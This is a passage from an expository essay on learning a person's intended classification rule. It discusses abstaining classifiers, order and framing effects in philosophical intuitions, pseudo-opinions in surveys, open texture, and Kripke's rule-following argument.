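The system can instead hand the case to a person. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) studies a classifier that may decline to give a label, for example so that a doctor can examine a difficult scan. The penalty is 1 for a wrong label and slightly less than the 0.5 expected from a random guess, such as 0.49, for an abstention. With a penalty of 0.49, the classifier abstains only if it has established that the probability of each label is between 49% and 51%. Being able to abstain greatly reduces the number of labels it has to ask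 for, because a learner that always has to give a label can spend many questions finding out which one is very slightly more likely, even though it hardly matters which it picks.

That penalty for abstaining suits ordinary mistakes, but with it the classifier would still label a scan as healthy if it was 60% sure, which no hospital would accept. With a lower penalty, the classifier hands over more cases. At 0.1, it would hand over any case where it was less than 90% sure.

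A classifier that abstains is easy to confuse with a person who abstains, because papers often use the same symbol, ⊥, for both. In Yan and colleagues' work, the person may abstain but the final classifier must label every input. In Zhu and Nowak's work, the classifier may abstain but the person always gives a label. In Frazier and colleagues' work, the teacher may abstain, and the learner must abstain on the same inputs.

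A classifier's uncertainty is often unrelated to a person's. A cautious learner that has never seen an American tank in sunshine should abstain on the first photograph of one, although anyone who knows the tanks can label it at once. Handing the case to a person works well there, but it works badly if the classifier is uncertain because people are, since that person may also say "I don't know".

A learner's hypotheses may all agree on an input that the person couldn't label. A learner that asks only when its hypotheses disagree will never ask about that input, so it will never find out that the person has no answer. To detect such cases, it has to ask about some inputs on which its hypotheses agree.

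### Different reasons for the same answer

The reason for an abstention affects what the abstention is evidence for and what the learner should do next. Nguyen and colleagues say the reason makes no difference to the learner, because it gets no label whatever the reason, but this is true of their method and not in general.

If the person abstains because they can't make out the picture, the learner gets almost no information about the rule. It should then ask a clearer question that separates the same hypotheses. Yan and colleagues' search treats a rise in abstentions as a sign that the boundary is close, so if pictures become harder to interpret in one direction, the search may move that way instead of toward the boundary.

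Even a mixture of reasons for abstaining weakens the evidence considerably. In the example with two hypotheses about waterbirds, suppose half of the constructed pictures are so blurred that the person always abstains, and the learner can't tell which ones. The chance of an abstention is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 under A and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 under B, so an abstention multiplies the odds in favor of A by only 1.45 instead of six.

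If facts are missing, the learner should supply them or ask a conditional question. The teacher who can't classify "running" in the sentence about Tom could do so if told that Tom plays that position in football. Leaving such an input out of the final rule would lose an answer the person could have given. If nobody has the facts yet, the learner can ask what the label would be in each case and apply the right one when the facts are known.

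An abstention reveals most about where the boundary lies when the case is genuinely borderline. In such cases, a three-way rule also describes the person's view better than any two-way rule. If a single boundary is needed in practice, someone has to choose it, and the learner shouldn't present that choice as something the person had already said.

Abstentions are hardest to interpret when people have no settled view, as may be the case with basketball jerseys. Asking more questions can lead the person to a decision, but the examples they happened to see first may have influenced it. In Huang and colleagues' model, the correct label already exists and the epiphany only reveals it, so the model can't represent a decision formed this way. A learner could test that assumption by showing similar examples to different people in different orders and comparing their decisions.

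The learner could also ask for the reason by replacing "I don't know" with several options: "I can't tell what this is", "I need to know more", "it could be either" and "I haven't made up my mind". People would have to make one extra choice each time they abstain, and the learner could then estimate a separate abstention rate for each reason. People may not always know which option applies, particularly when choosing between the last two. The options also don't help when people answer but should have abstained, such as survey respondents who give an opinion on a subject they have never thought about.

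## Are people's judgments about far-fetched cases stable?

People who have no view about a case may still give a definite answer, and you can't tell this from the answer alone. One way to check is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the case they read just before, and see whether their answer changes. Philosophers and psychologists have often done this with thought experiments, which tend to be far-fetched for the same reason that a learner's constructed questions are. Rival theories of knowledge or morality usually agree about everyday cases, so philosophers have to invent unusual ones where the theories disagree.

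### The man with a thermometer in his head

According to *reliabilism*, a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and the belief came from a reliable process. In 1990 the philosopher Keith Lehrer published a case meant to refute this theory. A surgeon implants a tiny device in the head of a Mr Truetemp, who doesn't know it is there. The device measures the temperature and makes him think of the right figure. Mr Truetemp never checks a thermometer. One day he thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Reliabilism implies he knows this, but Lehrer thought he clearly doesn't.

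The case is a disambiguation query for two theories of knowledge. The first is that a reliable belief is enough for knowledge, and the second is that the person also needs some reason to trust the belief. People with reliable beliefs usually have such a reason, so ordinary cases don't separate the theories.

In *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) gave students a simpler version, in which a falling rock rewires a man's brain with the same result. The students rated how far they agreed that the man knows the temperature, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.8 when they read this case first. It was 2.4 after a clear case of knowledge, about a chemistry professor who has read in a leading journal that mixing two cleaning products makes a poisonous gas. It was 3.2 after a clear case of ignorance, about a man who has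 a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and happens to be right. Swain and colleagues concluded that philosophers should not treat such unstable judgments as evidence.

The statistical support was weak. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, notes that the two main comparisons had p-values of 0.043 and 0.054, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. Ziółkowski (2019), in *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, repeated the experiment and did not find the effect. In a later experiment with 1,626 people, the average answer was 3.6 when people read the case alone and 3.5 when they read it after either of the other cases.

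The effect did reappear in one version with a yes-or-no question, where 39% of people said that the man knows the temperature when they read Truetemp alone, and 57% did after reading about the coin. But the case about the chemist made almost no difference (41%). When the wording was close to Lehrer's, the coin case made no clear difference (68%, against 61% for Truetemp alone). So there is little evidence that the preceding case changes people's verdicts on Truetemp. People do disagree about Truetemp, as their ratings in Ziółkowski's experiments covered the whole scale, but what they read beforehand explains little of the disagreement.

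### Philosophers and runaway trains

Order effects are much better established for the trolley problem. In the usual version, called Switch, diverting a runaway boxcar saves five people but kills one on a sidetrack. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a person in front of the boxcar, which most people think is worse than diverting it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave such pairs to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. When Push came first, 73% of the philosophers rated the two cases as morally equivalent, compared with 54% when Switch came first. The order effects were about as large for philosophers as for the comparison groups.

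At the end of the questionnaire, participants also judged the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming them as a side effect. In Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a post about the results, 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. Another pair of cases concerned moral luck, for example whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. 70% of philosophers accepted the doctrine when the order of both pairs favoured treating the cases differently, compared with 28% when the order of both favoured treating them alike. Among people with a doctorate in philosophy and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

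A larger experiment followed in 2015, with 497 philosophers and 921 other people with graduate degrees. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a Drop case, in which pulling a lever drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Each participant saw Switch and either Push or Drop, and rated the action in each from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between the two average ratings in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

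| Case | Average when seen first | Average when seen second | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The order of the cases affected judgments of Switch most. People who saw Switch first gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time, while those who saw Push first did so 45% of the time. Since the order was random, at least a fifth of participants would presumably have answered differently had they seen the cases in the other order.

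Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effects were no smaller. Nor were they smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or said they had a stable opinion about it before the study. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases alike when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second, although this comparison involved only 99 people.

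One earlier result did not recur: this time, philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect about equally often in both orders (59% and 62%). The evidence that order changes judgments about cases is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes which principles people accept. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on a philosophy news site, reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects among philosophers.

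The wording of a choice made an even larger difference. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Another version describes the first programme's outcome as 600 deaths instead of 200 people saved. Combining these with similar scenarios about a nuclear accident, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording gave the number of deaths, and 32% when it gave the number of people saved. For the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%.

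Some of this could be reasonable. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "600 people will die" means at least 600, the certain option is better in the first version. If that explained the answers, though, the wording should matter just as much in the second scenario a person reads, but answers there moved closer to an even split.

### Machery's argument

Edouard Machery is a philosopher who thinks results like these undermine a large part of philosophy. Machery (2017), in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, sets out the argument, which he calls Unreliability, roughly as follows:

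1. Unreliable judgments are seriously defective as evidence.
2. Most of the philosophical cases that researchers have tested produce unreliable judgments.
3. If most of the tested cases do, then most philosophical cases plausibly do.
4. If most judgments of some kind are plausibly this defective, people should not make judgments of that kind, except where they know that a particular one is an exception.
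5. Philosophers should therefore suspend judgment about a case unless they know that it produces reliable judgments.

The evidence for the second premise is that people's judgments about a case can vary with its presentation, as in the trolley experiments, or between groups, such as people from different cultures. Machery accepts that these differences are rarely very large, but argues that they can add up. For example, if each of five unrelated influences could change the answers of 10% of people, at least one of them could change the answers of about 41%.

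Machery suggests that philosophical cases have three features that disturb people's judgment: they are unusual, they separate properties that normally go together, and their irrelevant details are hard to keep apart from the point at issue. He doesn't blame the cases for being written down or hypothetical, since people judge newspaper stories and ordinary "what if" questions well enough. A review of the book in LSE Review of Books (2017) explains that philosophers can't simply avoid the first two features, because cases without them wouldn't distinguish theories that agree about everyday life.

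Herman Cappelen objects in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions* that unusual cases can be easy. Nobody has come across an orange elephant, but people could easily judge one. A waterbird on dry land also has Machery's second feature, since it separates the bird from its usual backdrop. It is still easy to label because the backdrop was never part of what people meant by "waterbird". Truetemp is harder because it separates being reliably right from having a reason to think so, and people may rely on both when they say that someone knows something. Machery's second feature therefore seems to cause trouble mainly when both of the separated properties count towards the concept.

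The third premise is also open to question. Researchers often choose cases because they expect people to disagree about them, so the tested cases may be less stable than the rest. One known exception is the *Gettier case*, in which someone has a good reason for a belief that is true only by luck, such as when they read the right time from a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours earlier. Machery himself says that judgments about these cases don't seem to differ between demographic groups, though he thinks very few cases are free of both kinds of effect.

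Kauppinen also defends philosophers' use of cases in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, arguing that expertise with thought experiments involves considering them in context and alongside other relevant cases. On this view, a questionnaire that presents cases in isolation doesn't test the skill ethicists claim to have. This may be right, but it gives little reason to trust an expert's quick verdict on a single unfamiliar case.

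### Stable groups and unstable people

Knobe expected instability and was surprised by how little he found. Larger experiments failed to replicate many of the early reports of it. For example, psychologists had claimed that people who feel disgusted make harsher moral judgments, even when the disgust is unrelated to the case. An analysis of 51 such studies, with 5,102 participants, found a small average effect (d = 0.11), which disappeared after a correction for unpublished negative results. One study with 57 participants found that a bitter drink made moral judgments much harsher (d = 1.22), but a repeat with 1,137 participants did not find this effect.

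Changes to the case itself usually have more reliable effects than changes to the surrounding situation, such as the smell of the room. Knobe describes a project that repeated a set of experiments in which researchers had changed the text people read, and got the original result in about 90% of them. Almost none of the repeated studies that changed only the surrounding situation got the original result.

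Disagreements can also be stable across regions. In a study across many countries, people read about a universe where earlier events completely determine everything that happens, and said whether anyone in it could have free will. Overall, 47% said yes and 53% said no, and the proportions did not differ significantly between regions.

Knobe accepts that trolley cases show order effects, but argues that these are narrow. Seeing Push first changes judgments about Switch, while seeing Switch first has little or no effect on judgments about Push. In Switch, the one person's death is a separate consequence from saving the five, and Wiegmann and Waldmann, whose work Knobe describes, think people normally concentrate on the rescue. They think reading Push, where the death is the means of saving the others, makes people notice the death more in Switch. If so, Push should not affect judgments about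 a case in which someone saves three people by shoving them out of the way and this causes another person's death, because the rescue and the death are not separate there. Wiegmann and Waldmann found no order effect in that case.

Researchers still disagree about how much philosophical intuitions differ between demographic groups. Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, call Knobe's picture of the research radically misleading and review studies in which groups do differ. Knobe, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, replies that the groups in those studies are still surprisingly similar, even where the differences are statistically significant. Part of the dispute is about how large a difference has to be to matter, since a real difference can be small.

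A learner that questions one person needs that person to give the same answer each time, and most of this evidence doesn't measure whether people do. Suppose half of one group always says that Mr Truetemp knows the temperature and the other half always says he doesn't, while everyone in a second group tosses a coin each time they hear the question. Both groups will split about evenly every time, whatever they read first. A researcher can tell them apart only by asking the same people twice. Everyone in the first group will repeat their answer, but only about half of the second group will.

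Psychologists have asked the same people twice about everyday categories, such as whether an olive is a fruit. How typical an item is of its category predicts both how consistently each person classifies it and how much people agree about it. So for these categories, disagreement between people is a useful sign that individuals may change their answers. Disagreement is weaker evidence of this in philosophical cases, where people might firmly hold opposing views.

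### Do outlandish cases matter in ethics?

Some philosophers object to far-fetched moral cases even if people judge them consistently. Jonathan Dancy, in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985), questioned whether a verdict on an imaginary case can show what to do in a real one. He is known for the view that a feature's moral weight depends on what else is present. For example, physical force may make it worse to sacrifice someone on a railway bridge but make no moral difference when a lifeguard drags a struggling swimmer ashore. We could then learn little about the lifeguard case from a person's verdict on the bridge case, even if that verdict were stable.

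Jakob Elster, in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011), discusses two objections to using far-fetched cases. The first is that moral principles are meant to guide people in this world, so it doesn't matter if they give unacceptable results in a very different one. The second is that people's intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Experiments on order and wording bear only on the second objection. The first depends on whether anyone will ever have to apply the principle in a very different world, and a case that is unfamiliar now may become common.

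Defenders of artificial cases compare them to laboratory experiments, which remove everything except the factor under study. The trolley cases show how this can work. In the 2015 experiment, the average ratings over both orders were 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch. Push and Drop both use a person's death as a means, but only Push involves physical contact. If no other difference between Push and Drop affected the ratings, contact would account for half of the 1.6-point difference between Push and Switch. A researcher who compared only Push and Switch might have attributed the whole difference to the doctrine of double effect.

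In a reply to a comment on the 2012 post, Schwitzgebel says it is nearly impossible to keep constant everything that could influence people's judgments, such as how gruesome the deaths are, how near the victim is and who dies first. He adds that the more closely the cases match, the smaller the difference in judgments. Closer matching therefore reduces the number of possible causes of a difference but makes the difference harder to detect.

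More far-fetched cases do not seem to get less stable answers. An implant that produces thoughts about the temperature is science fiction, but the case people see before it barely affects what most of them say about it. Diverting a train is physically ordinary, and the preceding case matters a good deal. Officials really do have to choose between public health programmes, and a change of wording moved philosophers' answers about such a choice by 47 percentage points. These experiments changed different things, so they don't rank the cases exactly, but they count against assuming that answers about realistic cases will be stable.

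### Opinions about a law that did not exist

Survey researchers have studied a more basic problem: people give opinions on things they can't know anything about. George Bishop and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. There was no such act, but about a third gave an opinion. When the question explicitly asked whether they had an opinion, roughly a tenth or less gave one.

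Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found much the same with real but very obscure bills on agricultural trade and monetary control. About 30% of people gave an opinion on the ordinary question, but about 10% did when the interviewer offered "no opinion" as an answer. Around two thirds of those who answered the ordinary question would therefore have abstained if they had been offered that option.

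In 1995 the *Washington Post* repeated the question about the Public Affairs Act, and more than four in ten people gave an opinion. Just over half did when the *Post* added that President Clinton, or the Republicans in Congress, wanted to repeal the act. People could use the added detail to decide which side they were on, even though it didn't describe what the act did.

Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith, in *Fictitious Issues Revisited* (2010), found that a significant minority of people in Britain would also give opinions on policies that did not exist. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do so, while people who knew more about politics were less likely. The effect of interest was stronger when people were asked about it first, perhaps because someone who has just claimed to follow politics is reluctant to admit they haven't heard of a bill. Sturgis and Smith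 concluded that people work out what the question is probably about and then answer using their party loyalties and what they have heard in political debate, rather than answering at random.

An answer about an invented law can therefore be quite stable. Someone who thinks there are too many laws may say "repeal it" every time, whatever order the questions come in. The answer reflects a real attitude towards legislation in general. If a learner recorded it as a view about this particular law, repeating the question would not reveal the mistake.

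An explicit "no opinion" option solves much of this problem because it removes the pressure to answer. It can also lose some genuine opinions, since people with weak views may choose it to save effort. And it helps only people who realise that they have no opinion. The professional philosophers in the trolley experiments mostly had opinions, but those opinions depended partly on the order of the questions.

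### Can people or researchers tell which answers will change?

The easiest way to spot a judgment that may be unstable is to ask people how confident they are in it. Wright (2010), in *On intuitional stability*, did this for several cases, including Truetemp. Wright found that many judgments were stable and that people had some awareness of which ones, since they were more confident about clear cases, such as the coin case, than about those where the order of the cases seemed to change their answers.

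Later experiments have only partly reproduced the order effects Wright found for Truetemp. In one of Wright's experiments, 84% of people said the Truetemp character had knowledge after reading about the coin, compared with 57% after reading a clear case of knowledge. In a larger repeat, the figures were 68% and 65%. Low confidence may therefore have been a useful sign that the case was difficult and that people disagreed about it, rather than a sign that their answers depended on the order of the cases.

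*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) offers an explanation of why people's more confident answers should be more stable. On this account, when people choose between two answers, they bring to mind a sample of considerations, and their confidence reflects how consistently these support the answer they choose. In effect, they estimate how likely they would be to make the same choice with a new sample.

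Suppose someone answers a question by thinking of seven considerations and going with the majority. If each has a 90% chance of favouring "yes", they will say "yes" 99.7% of the time, and their answers on two occasions will match more than 99% of the time. If each has only a 60% chance, they will say "yes" 71% of the time, and their two answers will match only 59% of the time. The considerations will then usually conflict, so the person will usually feel unsure. But about 18% of the time, at least six of the seven will agree, and the person will feel confident about an answer that could easily have been different.

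On this account, confidence measures how far a person's own thoughts agree, so it can be high when the answer is wrong. It may also be high when the order of the cases has influenced the answer. If reading Push brings the death of the one person to mind, most of what the reader then considers when judging Switch will involve that death, and this agreement may make them confident. Koriat's model was not designed to explain trolley judgments, but this would fit what Schwitzgebel and Cushman found. About 40% of their philosophers said they had already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem, and the order influenced them no less than it did the others. However, these philosophers were reporting on their past opinions, not their confidence in each answer, so the result doesn't directly contradict Wright's.

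Asking the same question twice can detect answers that depend on a passing thought, but not an influence that is the same both times. If the questionnaire always puts Push before Switch, a person may give the same answer in March and June even if they would have answered differently with Switch first.

Repeating a question may be even less useful for detecting wording effects. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, suggests that people who respond to the wording of the disease problem have three stable intuitions that conflict: one about the version that counts lives saved, another about the version that counts deaths, and a third that the two versions must have the same answer. Knobe reports having all three at once, much as a visual illusion persists after someone has explained it. If this is right, repeating either version would give the same answer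 every time, and only asking both versions would expose the conflict.

Reordering and rewording therefore test stability more thoroughly, but they need many people or a lot of time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 24% and 45%, a researcher needs about 76 people for each order. Detecting a difference between 45% and 50% takes about 1,600 for each order. A learner with a single user can't randomise, and the user can't judge the second case as if they hadn't read the first. The learner could instead ask about Switch alone, then ask about it again weeks later, after Push. If the answer changed, the learner would know that the first one wasn't settled, but not whether the order or something else had changed it. The learner could rule out only the influence it tested if the answer stayed the same.

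Such tests take a lot of effort, so they are best saved for cases in which two things the person cares about conflict, and cases that closely resemble another on which the person would give a different verdict. Questions that can be put in terms of either gains or losses are also worth asking both ways. If the person may never have heard of a subject, the learner should first ask whether they have a view on it at all.

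## Is there a fact about which rule a person meant?

Someone who gives the same answer whatever the order or wording of the questions may be reporting an intention they already had, or one they formed when they first heard the question and have kept to since. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with words and laws, asking whether what people have said and thought so far settles how a word or a law applies to a case that nobody foresaw.

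### A cat that grows to a gigantic size

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined going next door to check that there was a cat in the room. The animal looks, feels and purrs like a cat. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Is it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species? Waismann said that words like "cat" have *open texture*. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies.

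Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people's use of it varies even for familiar colours, and a paint manufacturer can fix that by choosing an exact boundary. No one can fix "cat" this way, because no one can list every surprise a definition would have to cover. The philosopher Simon Blackburn's example is "mother", which caused little trouble while the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once medicine allowed these to be different women, there was no point in asking which was the "real" mother.

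Shapiro and Roberts explain that when such a case turns up, people can decide it one way or the other, use the word in two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". All three change the language. Someone who has to answer yes or no can only do the first, even if they would prefer new terms.

Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The giant cat could raise either kind. A biologist might find that it has a growth disorder, in which case it was a cat all along and people didn't know enough about it. But if people knew everything about its biology and still couldn't say whether it was a cat, more research wouldn't help, because the question would be about what "cat" means.

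This distinction matters for another of Waismann's examples, a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers think that "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of familiar gold, and that ordinary speakers leave scientists to discover what that nature is. If so, the word already either covers or excludes the new substance, but the speaker can't tell which, so the person to ask is a chemist. This is less plausible for words like "chair" or "car", where there may be no hidden nature to discover. Shapiro and Roberts add that the right way to classify something can depend on the purpose, as when tomatoes are grouped with lettuce in a recipe but with oranges in biology.

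### Toy cars and war memorials

The best-known legal example comes from H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford. In a 1957 lecture, he considered a law against taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly covers cars, but does it cover bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes? Hart thought that every rule has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. Lon Fuller, a professor at Harvard, replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) with the example of a Second World War military truck that someone wants to set on a pedestal as a memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller used the truck to argue that the wording of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

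Hart returned to the park in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. The lawmakers had decided that peace and quiet was worth excluding cars. If they had never thought of an electric toy car, they had not decided whether a little peace mattered more than the children's fun. When the case came up, they would have to choose, and their choice would make their original aim more definite.

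The truck is plainly a vehicle, but the lawmakers would probably say at once that they never meant to ban memorials, because a truck on a pedestal disturbs nobody. Asking them would reveal something they already wanted. For the toy car, they would have to weigh two things they have never compared, so their answer is more likely to be a new decision.

### The islanders and the aeroplane

Mark Wilson's article *Predicate Meets Property* (1982) describes an isolated people, the Druids, who have only ever used "bird" for birds. Then an aeroplane reaches their island. If they first see it in the sky, they call it a bird. If they first find it crashed in the forest, with its crew camping around it, they call it a house and don't count aeroplanes as birds. *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman 1999) describes the Druids in the first case as then believing that "bird" had always meant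 "flying thing".

The islanders have the same past in both versions, including everything they have said or thought about birds. In each version they could all agree, feel sure, and give the same answer a year later. So agreement, confidence and consistency can't prove that their answer matches what they already meant before the aeroplane came.

In *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, Henry Jackman instead concludes that what people meant by a word can depend partly on how they use it later, a view called *temporal externalism*. He points out that we ordinarily credit people in the past with more definite meanings than their use of a word up to then could have fixed. So either later use also helps fix meaning, or meaning does not rest on use at all, and Jackman prefers the first option. On this view, islanders who first saw the aeroplane in the sky had meant "flying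 thing" all along.

In another article, *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman limits the view to changes that people make because they think they have discovered something. If the islanders called the aeroplane a bird only to avoid inventing a word, this would not affect what they had meant by "bird" before.

Even with this limit, temporal externalism is little help to someone who wants to use an answer as evidence. A questioner who shows the islanders a flying aeroplane will learn that they had always meant "flying thing", while one who shows them the wreck will learn that they hadn't. Both questioners will be right, but only because of what each chose to show.

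### Plus and quus

The islanders' word seems to leave aeroplanes open. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that would leave every new case open, even in arithmetic. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the definition of another operation, "quus":

x ⊕ y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

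The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes it, goes roughly like this:

1. The person works out 68 + 57 and answers 125.
2. A sceptic suggests that the person has always meant quus by "plus". To go on as before, they should answer 5.
3. The person's earlier sums can't refute this, because they all involved numbers below 57, where plus and quus give the same results.
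4. The person may have learned a general instruction, such as "put the two heaps together and count them". But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" too, so that it means something different for heaps of 57 or more.
5. A mental image or a special feeling can't help either, because someone who meant quus could have had the same one.
6. The sceptic lets the person remember everything and know every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour. If they still can't point to a fact that makes it plus, there is no such fact.
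7. The same argument will apply tomorrow to what the person means today, so there is no fact about that either.

So far, the person has added only finitely many pairs of numbers. Plus and quus give the same result for every one of those pairs, and so do infinitely many other functions. A thought could determine which of these functions the person meant only if it had a definite application to other pairs. But the person has also applied that thought in only finitely many cases, and those cases fit the interpretation that it picks out plus and the interpretation that it picks out quus equally well.

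This problem goes beyond having too few examples. A questioner can ask for 68 + 57, and the answer 125 seems to rule out quus. But the sceptic can reply that the person made a mistake or now means something else, or can move the threshold from 57 to a million. Everyday words have the same problem. The handout *Rule Following* suggests that someone who has used "bos" for cows might have meant "non-purple cow".

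Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and few philosophers accept it. But anyone who rejects it has to identify something that picks out plus for all numbers, and explain why the person *should* answer 125, not just predict what they will answer.

The argument applies to 68 + 57 as much as to giant cats, so it is no special reason to distrust answers about strange cases. To help a questioner, a reply to the argument would have to explain why "plus" already covers 68 + 57 and show whether "bird" already covered the aeroplane.

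### What could make it plus?

Perhaps the person means plus because they are disposed to answer with the sum. One problem is that people's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so large that a person would die before they finished reading them, so the person has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can then redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, contrasts these finite dispositions with the endless truths about how someone ought to use the word if they mean plus.

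Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions have no such limit. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if someone strikes it near the star Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, someone might be disposed to give the sum of even enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be there without its nature changing, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe. That brain would also let them beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't make them a potential world champion now.

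People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means by "plus", then 28 is the right answer. Jared Warren suggests counting only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when a person is clear-headed and nothing interferes with their thinking. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that someone who meant quus could still mistakenly give sums in those conditions. To rule this out, the description of normal conditions would apparently have to specify that the person means plus, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

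The islanders raise a different problem for this view. They are disposed to say "bird" if they first see the aeroplane flying and "house" if they first find it wrecked, and neither condition is abnormal. Their dispositions therefore show that the word left the case open, but don't determine a single answer.

David Lewis proposed in 1983 that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning roughly that the things that have them are more alike. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, while "quadding" means doing something different. On his view, when both fit a person's past use, the person means the more natural one, even where the person has no dispositions. But Boghossian sees no obvious sense of "natural" that covers both physical properties, such as electric charge, and mathematical functions.

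Another objection is that Lewis's proposal gives speakers too little say over what they mean. People usually know what they mean by "plus" without working out which functions are natural. Suppose that being an animal of a certain ancestry is more natural than being a thing that flies. The islanders who called the aeroplane a bird would then be wrong about their own word, even if they all agreed after careful thought. James Shaw's version of the idea avoids Lewis's theory of properties by relying on ordinary notions of regularity and uniformity, but applying "bird" to flying things is also a fairly uniform way to use the word.

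In Kripke's own solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, no fact about a person makes it true that they mean plus. Others in the community can still properly say that the person means plus if the person's answers agree with theirs often enough. This practice is useful because, for example, it helps customers avoid a grocer who counts apples bizarrely.

The philosopher Crispin Wright (1984), not the researcher who tested people's confidence, objects that a community does no better than a lone speaker. The community has also added only finitely many pairs of numbers, and those sums fit quus too. If nothing in one person's past fixes the answer to a new sum, it is hard to see how including more people would. Agreement doesn't help with the aeroplane either, because all the islanders could agree whichever way they first saw it.

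Wright later proposed that a person's best judgment about what they intend determines what they intend. This would explain why people usually have authority about their own intentions, and it suggests asking what someone would say after ideal reflection. But a judgment has to be about something, and the sceptic can ask what makes the judgment "I meant plus" about plus instead of quus. Wright takes judgment as basic and doesn't try to answer this.

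It's also unclear what makes reflection ideal. If it is ideal only when it leads people to what they really meant, the proposal is circular in the same way as Warren's. If ideal reflection means careful thought with all the facts, the islanders could still reach different conclusions, depending on how they first saw the aeroplane. Even if a questioner required people to reach the same conclusion from every starting point, this would not prove that they had meant it beforehand, since a good argument could persuade everyone of something that none of them had considered.

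Many philosophers conclude that meaning can't be explained in other terms. John McDowell, for example, thinks the sceptic wrongly assumes that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpretation before it can apply to anything. If he is right, people can simply mean plus. This may well be the right reply to the sceptic, but it doesn't show which unforeseen cases a particular person's intention covers. To find that out, a questioner needs evidence about the person, such as what they were trying to achieve and which cases they had thought about.

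### Finding out, filling in and deciding

Suppose a councillor wrote "No vehicles in the park" some years ago, after complaints about motorcycles. Someone could now ask her whether the rule covers an electric scooter, which is quiet but fast enough to hurt people, and whether it covers a child's pedal car with a loud siren, which is noisy but harmless. A rule against dangerous vehicles would cover only the scooter, while a rule against noisy ones would cover only the pedal car. What her answer shows depends on what she had in mind when she wrote the rule.

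She may have had a *determinate intention that is hard to access*. A motorcycle had hit a child, and she meant to keep out anything that could do the same. She has since forgotten the accident and remembers only the noise, so she says that scooters are fine. Her answer is fallible evidence of what she meant, like a witness's memory. If such answers are right four times out of five, this one multiplies the odds of the noise rule over the danger rule by four, although here it is misleading. The minutes of the council meeting might correct it. The order of the questions could affect what she remembers, and so which rule a questioner arrives at, but not which rule she meant. With enough good evidence, questioners who start with different cases should end up with the same rule.

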